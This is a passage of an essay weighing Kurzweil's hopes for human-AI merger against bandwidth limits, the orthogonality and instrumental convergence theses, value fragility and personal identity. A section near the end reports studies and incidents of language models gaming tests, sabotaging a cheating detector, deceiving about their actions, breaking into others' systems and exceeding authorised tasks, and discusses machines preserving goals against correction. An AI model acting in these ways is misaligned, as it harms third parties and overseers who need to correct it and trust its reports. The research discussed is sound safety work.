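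Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why a brain interface's data rate can exceed the rate at which its user communicates. Software can decode only some of the neural activity that the interface records, and the person means only some of what is decoded. For example, someone choosing a word may briefly activate several others. A device that transmitted them all would have a higher data rate, but the extra words would be ones the person had decided against. The figure of 200 bits per second in Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes the hardware, and no patient has communicated at that speed.

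The closest anyone has come to the merger that Kurzweil describes may be a Neuralink prototype from October 2026. According to Tesla Mag, a patient who can no longer speak can now think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, an AI system from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer. This could change his life, but it gives him roughly what a healthy person gets by talking to a phone.

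### How far away the nanobots are

Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every thread inserted into the cortex displaces tissue, so surgeons can't keep adding them indefinitely. Neuralink's new patent covers a different approach, in which lab-grown neurons would lie on the surface of the brain and grow into it. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026 to look for a link that uses molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Both companies seem to agree with Kurzweil that wires are not the long-term way to connect brains to computers.

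Kurzweil's own alternative, nanobots that fit inside capillaries, is a long way off. In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented swimming robots that carry their own sensors and computer and measure about 200 by 300 micrometres. A capillary is 5 to 10 micrometres wide. If robots like these shrank at the rate Kurzweil assumed when he forecast nanobots by about 2030, they would take about twenty more years, until the mid-2040s, to fit inside one.

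In November 2025, Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT reported getting simpler devices into the brains of mice. The researchers attached tiny electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the animals' veins. The cells carried the devices out of the bloodstream and into an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons when the researchers shone infrared light on them. The devices do not record, compute or send messages, and they go to inflamed tissue because immune cells do. Still, they are good evidence that electronics can get into the brain without surgery, one of the less likely-sounding parts of Kurzweil's plan.

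### Would a faster link make anyone think faster?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubts that brain-computer interfaces will produce superintelligence. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person has much less reason to, because most of what an implant could offer is available from a device outside the head.

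Bostrom's other objections would apply even if nanobots were perfectly safe. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. Extra data would do little for a person's thinking unless the rest of the brain could make sense of it. Brains also have no common format for storing ideas, so a computer could not simply transmit an idea to a brain. Upgrading everything that interprets the data would mean replacing most of the brain. Bostrom observes that this amounts to building an AGI, which would not need to be inside a person's head.

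He is probably too pessimistic about the lack of a common format. Software now learns each patient's activity patterns from examples, which is how the typing implants work, and could perhaps learn to send signals the same way. Some evidence comes from 2018, when a team that included Ted Berger, whose electronic neurons Kurzweil had cited in 2001, recorded activity in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients as they formed memories. When the team stimulated the same area with patterns based on these recordings, the patients' memory scores rose by more than a third. But the stimulation strengthened the patients' own memories and did not add outside knowledge.

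The slowness of the rest of the brain is a bigger obstacle. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements of how quickly people take in or act on information and puts the rate at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, Neuralink's fastest typists convey about 3 bits per second.

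People process information slowly even when they aren't using their fingers. In one competition, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of just under 12 bits per second, and then took slightly longer to turn the faces. Some other activities have higher rates, such as speech at 39 bits per second and reading at up to 45, so "tens of bits" would be a safer summary than ten. The senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits per second.

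Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks people communicate with computers too slowly to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". People could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as if all thousand were waiting to get out, but they have them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, which is no faster than he could communicate by telephone.

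Neuralink's results so far fit this prediction, since its patients have matched healthy mouse users without far surpassing them. They aren't a clean test, though, because the software and the cursor also limit performance.

Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, has a commercial interest in defending fast brain-computer links, but he accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that people make decisions slowly. He argues that fast links are still useful because there is more to life than decisions. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop after seeing a cat and the right hoop after seeing a dog. Each decision is only one bit, but watching, aiming and throwing involve far more information, and they are what makes the game fun. This is a strong argument for restoring sight and movement to people who have lost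 them. It doesn't help Kurzweil, and Angle acknowledges that it doesn't support the hope of transcending human limits. He writes that if the mind is slower than the body, the best candidate for replacement may be "our thinking".

Kurzweil has a better reply, because he wants to add to the part of the brain that does the thinking, not just speed up typing. Parts of the brain exchange information much faster than people speak or type. About 200 million nerve fibres join the brain's two halves. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, so the two halves could exchange up to 2 billion bits per second, compared with 10 for a person typing. If the cloud were connected to the brain as richly as the halves are to each other, it might work like an additional hemisphere.

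A link of that size would need about 200,000 times as many contacts as Neuralink has electrodes, or nearly eighteen doublings. If the number doubled every year, it would be large enough in about 2044, just in time for Kurzweil's date. But in 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had been doubling about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, the link would arrive in about 2150.

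The estimate of 10 bits per second also measures only how many choices people make, not how good those choices are. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about five bits, whether the player is a beginner or a world champion. A person with a larger neocortex could still make choices at 10 bits per second but make much wiser ones. The objection therefore doesn't rule out Kurzweil's hope for new kinds of thought. It weakens his hope of matching a machine's speed more, at least for anything the biological brain has to do itself.

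### A mind that is almost all machine

Kurzweil's 2001 formula and his estimate at the time of the brain's capacity imply that $1,000 would buy computing power equal to about 120 million human brains in 2045. Under later, slower estimates, biology would still provide only a tiny share of the computing power.

| Basis for the estimate | Outside computing in 2045, in brains | Share of biology in the merged mind |
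|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula, with $1,000 of computing | 120 million | 0.0000008% |
| A mind extended about a millionfold, as in his recent forecasts | 1 million | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 of computing, if it matched one brain in 2023 and doubles every 16 months | 90,000 | 0.001% |

Kurzweil is right that enhanced people can keep pace with AI in terms of capacity. A merged person would have almost exactly as much capacity as a separate AI running on the same computer, but this is because the brain would add so little. On the first estimate, it would give the merged person an advantage of less than a millionth of 1%.

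It could also be a serious disadvantage, because every step that waits for a biological brain happens at biological speed. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a job that cannot go faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose that the brain has to do a fraction b of the work, and that the machine does the rest a million times faster than a person could, as in Kurzweil's example of enhanced scientists. The merged mind as a whole is faster by a factor of:

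1 / (b + (1 − b)/1,000,000)

| Share of the work left to the biological brain | How much faster the merged mind is |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| One part in a million | 500,000 times |
| None | 1,000,000 times |

A merged person who used the biological brain for 1% of the work would be ten thousand times slower than an AI, because the machinery would have to wait for the brain. Competition between companies, armies or scientists would put people under pressure to use their biological brains less. They could keep pace by letting the machinery do nearly everything, but they would then have to control it with very few decisions.

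Perhaps a merged person could stay in control with very few bits per second. Brains already work in roughly this way. In Zheng and Meister's figures, ten bits per second of choices direct a nervous system that handles a billion. Jiang gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube, who decides a few times a second which face to turn, while the spinal cord, the cerebellum and practised fingers handle the grip, force and timing. The solver is still in control. A merged person might choose goals in the same way and leave the cloud to work out how to achieve them.

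The comparison with fingers fails because fingers can't plan. The outside part of a merged mind would need to reason, predict and persuade to be much use against a superintelligence. It would also choose which options the person sees. Someone who chooses at ten bits per second can pick one of about a thousand options each second, but the outside part would already have rejected all the others, so it would do most of the choosing. Kurzweil's link could also make neurons fire or stop them from firing, so a machine with bad aims might change what the person wanted to approve.

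Kurzweil could answer that the person won't have a separate machine to steer, because by 2045 the machinery will be part of the person. Whether it will be depends on what makes someone the same person and on whether the new parts share the old part's values. But calling the machinery part of the person would not make it safe, just as a tumour is dangerous even though it is part of the body.

Copying a whole brain into a computer would avoid the bottleneck, because all of the person's thinking would then run at machine speed. Kurzweil's 2001 essay discusses this too, and he expected it to be possible to map every neuron and connection in the human brain by the end of the 2020s. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The following year, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain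 has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a working copy would require more than a map of the connections. At the current rate of progress, brain copying will not be possible in time to help people keep up with an AI that arrives in 2029.

### Which comes first?

Kurzweil predicts that AGI will arrive at least a few years before the brain link, so people would be unenhanced during those years. Recent critics have noticed this flaw, but J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, had already made a related point in The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), when the magazine invited responses to an article by Kurzweil.

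Hall thought Kurzweil's forecasts were about as good as anyone could make, but too cautious about AI. He expected AI to arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. He thought Kurzweil had "finessed" the problem of runaway AI by assuming that engineers would model machines on human brains, which would give them human morals as well. Hall agreed that this would be wise but feared that there was an easier way to build AI. Companies were already using decision software that their managers could not understand, and they would need to develop it only a little further to get software that made better decisions than the managers did, at least for profits.

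Kurzweil published a reply to another contributor, Richard Eckersley, but not to Hall. Hall was too optimistic about dates. He thought programs that learn for themselves might easily come within ten years, and that human-level AI could follow one or two decades ahead of Kurzweil's forecast. But he also worried that AI would arrive before the brain scans that would make it humanlike, and he was right about that order. Engineers built today's most capable systems by training them on text while researchers were still scanning the brains of flies and mice. The same reasoning applies to AI arriving before the links that would let people join it.

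The gap could be much longer than Kurzweil's schedule suggests. Neuralink needed almost three years to get from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial, and its patients are people with severe paralysis, who have the most to gain. If the first person received brain nanobots in 2030 and progress took as long, the pivotal trial would begin at the end of 2032. Approval for patients would come later, and approval for healthy people later still. Widespread adoption would also take time. If the number of people with implants doubled every year from 30 in late 2026, it would pass a million in about 2041 and a billion in about 2051. Neuralink's total grew by only about half in the ten months to November 2026.

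The most promising reply to this problem is that AI might shorten these delays. A system as capable as the best human engineers, running in millions of copies, could design nanobots and simulate their effects far faster than people can. If it could predict harm reliably enough, regulators might accept fewer years of trials. Kurzweil expects simulation to replace much human testing. But someone still has to observe what the devices do in real brains over several years, and AI can't speed up that wait.

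Kurzweil's plan would also have people accept brain implants from a machine already more intelligent than they are. They would have to trust the design because they could not fully check it. Kurzweil offers this merger with AI as a reason not to fear it, yet people would need to know that an AI was trustworthy before letting it build the implants. If they could establish that, they would already have solved most of the problem the merger was supposed to solve.

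Kurzweil's other reply is that enhancement has already begun. A phone extends its owner's memory and sense of direction, and an AI assistant now extends the ability to write and reason. A respectable philosophical argument supports counting such tools as part of the mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. They argue that because the notebook is always with him and he automatically trusts what he reads there, it does the job of his memory and so is part of his mind.

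An AI assistant on a phone could meet the same conditions without surgery or a clinical trial. The condition about trust is harder to meet safely, because Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas an assistant chooses what to tell its user. Someone who automatically believes a superintelligent assistant has stopped supervising it, but checking everything it says would limit them to the speed at which they can read. Phones and assistants may help experts find mistakes in systems of about their own level, but not keep up with a system far beyond it.

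### Enhancing people before building AI

Some of the people most frightened of superintelligence agree with Kurzweil that people should be made more intelligent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, support this, but they want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI first. They think today's researchers can't reliably tell a sound plan for aligning a superintelligence from one that only looks sound, and that more intelligent researchers might be able to.

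People need less enhancement if it comes before superintelligence. Kurzweil's enhanced people have to keep up with machines whose capacity doubles every year, so they need an extension that doubles as well, and biology becomes a tiny share of their intelligence. In the plan that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, people would have no machine to keep up with. They would need only enough extra intelligence to solve a difficult scientific problem, and their brains could remain entirely biological. The arithmetic about tiny shares and slow steps doesn't apply to this plan. Vinge's worry that enhancement could create a sinister elite does, since a small group of unusually intelligent people would decide how to build something that affects everyone.

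Enhancement would also be slow. The method closest to existing medicine is to test embryos during fertility treatment and implant the one with the best genetic prospects. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise the child's expected IQ by up to about 11.5 points, and the best of a hundred by about 19. This assumes that geneticists can identify most of the relevant genes, which they cannot yet do. Gene therapy or brain implants that made healthy adults much more intelligent would be quicker, but nobody has developed either. Children born through embryo selection in 2028 would be 25 in 2053, so a halt that waited for them to become researchers would have to last until eight years after 2045, Kurzweil's predicted date for the Singularity.

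## Would machines that grow out of human civilisation keep human values?

Some people would never merge with AI, and nobody could do so immediately, so Kurzweil also needs a reason to trust machines that stay separate from people, and he finds it in their origin. In his 2001 essay, he predicts that most of civilisation's intelligence will become nonbiological, and that by 2100 the nonbiological part will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He argues that it will still be "derivative of biological design", so civilisation "will remain human". He even expects civilisation to fit people's idea of what is human better than it does today.

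Kurzweil says that superhuman minds could look after unenhanced people using a trivial share of their resources, but they would also need a motive. He writes that they would be fulfilling the wishes of "a revered biological legacy", so the motive has to come from the reverence, which he assumes without explaining. Whether they looked after people would depend more on that reverence than on the resources required, because an indifferent mind might not spend even a trivial amount.

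### Descent, resemblance and concern

Kurzweil's premise is that the machines will descend from people, resemble them and care about them. Each of these three claims can be true without the others. A con artist resembles his victims enough to know what will fool them, but he doesn't care what happens to them. A dog is unrelated to its owner and thinks very differently, but it can be devoted to that person. Descent is the easiest claim to accept, because people will build the first machines and those machines will help to build the rest.

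Kurzweil assumes that engineers would copy the brain, so the machines descended from human civilisation would have a biological design and resemble humans. Today's developers have not copied the brain. Elsewhere in the essay he uses "human" more broadly, calling the new intelligence human because it is "fully derivative of the human-machine civilization". Today's AI still fits that description, but so does nerve gas, so fitting it does not show that a machine would keep human values.

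Hibbard made a similar objection to the 2005 version of the argument, in which AI reflects human values because it "will be us". He pointed out that people could argue against regulating nuclear weapons on the same grounds, since humans build and control those too.

### Can a superintelligence have any goal?

In 1997 Yudkowsky believed roughly that machines would become kinder as they became more intelligent, whatever values they started with. He had given up this view by about 2003. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formulated the opposite view as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end.

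Bostrom's argument starts from the fact that the search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. A mind that could work out how to cure malaria could use the same skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. Even if some moral truths can motivate those who understand them, a strong enough existing desire could outweigh that motivation. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

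The thesis has limits, since a very simple machine couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also doesn't claim that every goal is equally likely. He suspects that simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be the easiest to build in, and that human values would be much harder.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon replied in 2021 that a machine able to threaten humanity would need a richer kind of intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals. They expect this reflection to lead it towards ethical coherence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini answer in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's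 explanation of why reflection might not help. Someone with a false belief has a reason to correct it when their predictions fail, but the world doesn't correct a bad goal in the same way.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, gives a reason to doubt that a machine with a strange goal would be harmless. Agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including survival, more intelligence, better technology and more resources. They will also try to keep their present goals, because changing them would make the old ones less likely to be achieved. A machine that calculates pi can produce more digits if nobody switches it off and it has more computers. It might cooperate with people while that helped, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

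Bostrom shows that even a modest goal can create an unlimited demand for resources, which is a problem for Kurzweil's point that looking after people would take very few. A machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that it had really made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but any gain would be worth having because the machine had no other goal. It would therefore have a use for the resources people need, even though these might be a tiny share of the total.

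A machine's tendency to keep its present goals could support Kurzweil's case, though. If the first superintelligence inherited concern for people, it would have a reason to protect that concern as it redesigned itself. But it would protect a slightly wrong goal just as carefully, and resist anyone who tried to correct it. Safety therefore depends on which goals a machine has when it becomes powerful enough to defend them.

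### How much could a machine leave out?

It might be good enough for machines to inherit human values approximately. Children don't share all their parents' values, and most parents accept that. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that superintelligence is different, and that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality will contain almost nothing of worth. He says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, but he worries that leaving out a single part of human values could make the rest worthless.

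A machine that inherited every human value except boredom could work out the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Another machine might care about how people feel but not about whether their feelings reflect reality. It could fill the universe with beings who feel that they have made a discovery or helped a friend when they have done neither. A machine that valued discoveries but not anyone's experience of them could keep making them with no one to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't certain that this is possible.

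He doesn't expect such a machine to notice what is missing. He sees human boredom as just one method that evolution happened to produce for getting animals to try new things. A machine maximising something would explore as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option it had found.

A future without conscious experience is a particular problem for Kurzweil because he thinks nobody could detect it. His 2001 essay says that no objective test can show whether something is conscious, since science can measure only behaviour and other outward signs. He expects machines that claim to be conscious to be persuasive enough that people will believe them, and he calls this a political prediction, not a philosophical argument. If he is right, conscious experience, which Yudkowsky most fears losing, could disappear from a civilisation while all its members insisted that they still had it.

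However, the fragility argument may be too strong, because it also applies to humans. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the same bliss, or happy lives with no contact with reality, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future too. Moral systems that agree about ordinary cases, such as stealing from the poor, can recommend very different universes when taken to extremes. If every small difference in values would ruin the future, people couldn't trust anyone else with it, or even themselves after a book had changed their minds.

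Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks many people would do far better than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. His argument suggests that much of the danger comes from giving one mind, human or artificial, the power to reshape everything. Spreading AI among billions of people, as Kurzweil wants, would reduce that danger because no single set of values would have to be exactly right. But the argument also implies that a superintelligent person isn't safe just because they are a person.

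### Building in the concern

If machines don't inherit concern for people from the civilisation that produces them, somebody has to build it in. Hibbard proposes one way to do this, which is to design AI with no wish to get around its safeguards. He also wants governments to regulate the engineers, because AI that develops without rules will extend the military and economic competition that already exists. He expects some people to break the rules and build machines with other motives, so he proposes investing in AI systems that obey the rules and can help find and eliminate those that don't. He notes that Kurzweil recommends much the same approach to engineered viruses and nanobots.

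Hibbard also found Kurzweil inconsistent about markets and secrecy. Kurzweil trusts the open market with AI and opposes secretive government programmes, yet in October 2005 he and Bill Joy argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard thinks AI is far more dangerous than a virus, so he cannot see why it should have weaker controls.

Kurzweil's plan depends on engineers being able to choose a machine's motives. The orthogonality thesis partly supports him, because it allows that a superintelligence could in principle have good goals as easily as bad ones. But it provides no method for giving a machine good goals or checking that it has them.

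### Would people really build a random mind?

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, accepts that minds friendly to people are probably a small fraction of all possible minds. But he objects to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky that the first machines won't be a random sample of possible minds, because people will engineer and teach them, roughly as builders produce houses even though most possible arrangements of bricks aren't houses. He argues that the machines' descendants won't be a random sample either.

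Goertzel therefore thinks it matters little that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal. He says the laws of physics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody spends much time worrying about that. He thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky have shown that disaster is possible and then written as though they had shown it was likely.

He has similar doubts about instrumental convergence, because survival and resources seem to him like the concerns of an evolved animal. He compares the thesis to a dog assuming that superintelligent dogs will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields. He also argues that a mind competing with others might do better by not trying to preserve its goals. It could then create whatever successor was most likely to win, while rivals that preserved their goals would be limited to successors that resembled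 them.

But this argument weakens Kurzweil's case more than Bostrom's. If minds that don't care whether their successors share their goals outcompete the rest, human values could disappear within a few generations, even if the first machines had them. Goertzel tends to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AGI free to modify itself will probably stop pursuing the goals it started with. Unlike them, he sees no reason to think that human extinction would probably follow. The machines might find somewhere else to live and leave people alone, which would be a fairly good outcome for people, though the machines' civilisation would not have remained human.

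Goertzel's most useful suggestion for Kurzweil's case is that AI could absorb values from its dealings with people, without anyone writing those values down. Many of Bostrom's examples involve a machine that takes a written goal too literally, such as one that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. A machine that had learned what people mean by happiness might not make that mistake. Goertzel admits that it could still learn the wrong lessons, or seem kind while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. He suggests experimenting on systems less intelligent than people to learn when such betrayals happen.

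Bales and colleagues agree that the important question is which goals future systems will actually have, and think both sides should pay more attention to it. There was little evidence on this in 2015, but there is now a good deal more from language models.

### What language models have inherited

Language models are fairly close to what Goertzel had in mind. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection of human writing. To do this well, the network has to learn a lot about what people want, fear and disapprove of. Today's models have learned, for example, that someone who asks to be happy doesn't want a paralysed face. They resemble people in this respect even though nobody copied a brain to make them, which is better evidence for Kurzweil's premise than anything he had in 2001.

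But human writing contains villains as well as saints, and a model that can predict all of it can imitate either. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and some answers said that AI should enslave people. A team at OpenAI later linked this kind of change to an internal pattern that resembled a villainous character, and found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Apparently the model had learned many kinds of human character, and a little extra training could change which one it imitated.

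Developers also train models to get results, for example by rewarding them when their code passes a test. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this training can go wrong. In one, the developers reward something slightly different from what they want. Developers wanted one system to win a boat race but rewarded it for scoring points, so it steered in circles and collected points without finishing. In the other, the reward is right but the system learns a goal that fits only its training situations. A system that had to collect apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, then kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

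A language model can learn more than one bad habit from this kind of reward. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to pass coding tests by cheating. When they asked it to work on a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of cases. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour went away. When cheating was forbidden, the model seems to have taken its own cheating as a sign of what sort of character it was.

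The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to do well on a test. METR investigated and concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that investigators later found similar unauthorised activity aimed at systems belonging to the United Nations and the Australian government. The agents do not seem to have wanted to harm anyone, but they used other people's computers to get the result they wanted. This is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts. It is also very human behaviour, since students cheat in exams for much the same reason. An AI can therefore resemble people and still ignore their interests.

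Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

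GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor both came out of human civilisation, but Astra was more capable and behaved worse. A single comparison doesn't establish a trend, but it does show that greater ability doesn't automatically bring better behaviour. OpenAI's response gives Kurzweil's case some support. The company found the problem before the public release, and Asianet Newsable reports that it plans to train the underlying model further. It has also introduced monitoring software meant to flag unusual behaviour by its agents within 15 minutes.

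Researchers have had some success in making models more honest. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that they had taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against acting covertly. The share of tests in which it broke such rules fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to realise it was being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour when it thought it was being watched.

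These results support Hibbard more than Kurzweil. The models all learned from human writing, but their behaviour depended heavily on what developers did next. Deliberate training made some much better behaved, and careless training made others worse. All the evidence comes from systems that people can still test, retrain or withhold, so it is only a limited guide to how a superintelligence would behave when nobody could do those things.

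### Who survives a merger?

Merging with AI could avoid the problem of getting machines to inherit human values, because an enhanced person would already have them. This works only if the enhanced being is still the same person, and Kurzweil has given conflicting answers about whether it would be.

*This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an excerpt from Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind*, starts with a thought experiment in which scientists scan your brain while you sleep and build a more durable body with all your memories and habits of thought. In the morning you meet this copy, whom Kurzweil calls You 2. It believes that it is you, and your friends might not notice if it took your place. But if the scientists offered to dispose of your old body, you would probably object. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but somebody else.

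He then imagines surgeons replacing one small part of your brain with an artificial part that does the same job, much as implants already do for some deaf people. You have the same memories and personality after the operation, so there is no good reason to think you have become someone else. You have another operation, then another, until nothing biological is left. There is never a second person, so you seem to have survived.

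But you would now be exactly like You 2, with the same patterns in the same kind of artificial brain. If You 2 is somebody else, the person who emerges from the last operation seems to be somebody else too.

Kurzweil had set out this puzzle years earlier, including in Edge's *WHAT IS YOUR QUESTION?* (2002). He included the essay again in *celebrating*, a selection of writings marking the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book. In it, Kurzweil (2020) concludes that "gradual replacement also means the end of me", but immediately objects that the body is always replacing its own molecules. If gradual replacement is fatal, he must have died many times already. He leaves the question open there, but in his 2012 book he concludes that the person survives. He compares a person to a river, whose shape persists while its water changes, and says that artificial parts will be just another example of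 the body's normal turnover.

| Procedure | What happens to the original brain | Kurzweil's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a brain | It stays as it was | The copy is somebody else |
| Copying a brain, then destroying it | Nothing is left | The original person is dead |
| Replacing a brain gradually | Artificial parts take over one by one | The person ends, in the essay he chose again in 2020; the person survives, in the 2012 book |

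The 2012 answer makes sense if survival depends on how someone reached their present state as well as on the state itself. A perfect replica of a painting isn't the original, even if nobody can tell them apart. But Kurzweil would then have to say how gradual the replacement needs to be. Replacing 1% of the brain each year would take a century, while replacing all of it in one second would be almost the same as destroying the brain and making a copy. He doesn't say where between these two speeds a person would stop surviving.

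Even slow replacement is a poor model for the merger Kurzweil predicts. The thought experiment changes a mind's materials but keeps its pattern the same, whereas in a merger the pattern itself would grow enormously. If a mind doubled in size every year, half of it would always be less than a year old, and 97% would be less than five years old. Kurzweil's comparison with a river doesn't fit such a mind, because it depends on the pattern changing slowly.

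Kurzweil could answer that people already survive great changes. An adult has very little in common with the baby they used to be, but is still the same person. This is a good argument that humanity could survive a great change, but it makes it harder to argue that human values would survive too, because nobody expects adults to want what they wanted as babies.

### Would the enhanced person still care?

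Someone deciding whether to merge with machines has a personal reason to ask if they would survive, but everyone else has more reason to ask what the enhanced person would want. These questions can have different answers, since people often change their values without becoming someone else, and two different people can share the same values. The enhanced successor could also be a new person with new aims.

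Bostrom says a digital mind made from a human brain might keep the person's motives even after it became superintelligent, but that copying, running or enhancing the mind could easily corrupt its values. Kurzweil avoids this possibility in his thought experiments by assuming that every operation preserves all the patterns that matter. But small changes to the brain can alter what people want. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease, for example, have turned cautious patients into compulsive gamblers. A link that added a million times the brain's capacity would have many more ways to change what someone wants, and a person who enjoyed the new desires might not complain.

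People also sometimes choose to change their values. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake but not yet feeling that love. An enhanced person might decide just as freely to stop caring about the unenhanced. If they thought a million times faster, they could do a million years' worth of thinking about it in one year, and few human commitments have lasted even a thousand years.

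Hibbard worries about the opposite outcome, in which enhanced people keep their old values, including the instinct to compete. Carlsmith observes that much of what people value is selfish or limited to their family and community. People also value concern for strangers, but they often put their other values first. An enhanced person could therefore keep every human value after the merger and still treat unenhanced people badly. Hibbard wanted Kurzweil to explain this to the public, so that people could decide whether they wanted such a society before anyone created it.

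## Is it safer to press ahead or to slow down?

Bill Joy read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out, believed much of it, and concluded that people should give up some kinds of research. Kurzweil replied that giving them up would be more dangerous than continuing. Both men were thinking mainly about engineered viruses and nanobots, but the argument is now about AI itself. In 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies called for limits on their own industry.

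### Joy's case for giving up research

In his 2000 essay, Joy accepted that computers in 2030 could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, which he thought would be enough for the intelligent robots Kurzweil predicted. He considered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons because a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials a bomb requires. He also feared them more because a virus or a nanobot can copy itself, while a bomb explodes only once.

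Joy agreed with Kurzweil that each small step towards these technologies would be sensible, but thought that together the steps would add up to "great power and, concomitantly, great danger". He described his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Getting used to the changes would not by itself make them less dangerous.

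Joy also doubted that defences would work. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested protecting the world with a shield of nanobots, but Joy feared that the shield might attack living things by mistake, as the immune system attacks the body in some diseases. Kurzweil answered in 2005 that nobody would choose to live without an immune system just because it sometimes goes wrong.

Joy thought the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which means giving up research into a technology because it is too dangerous. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but terrorists and hostile countries could then have copied them easily. An international treaty banned them in 1972.

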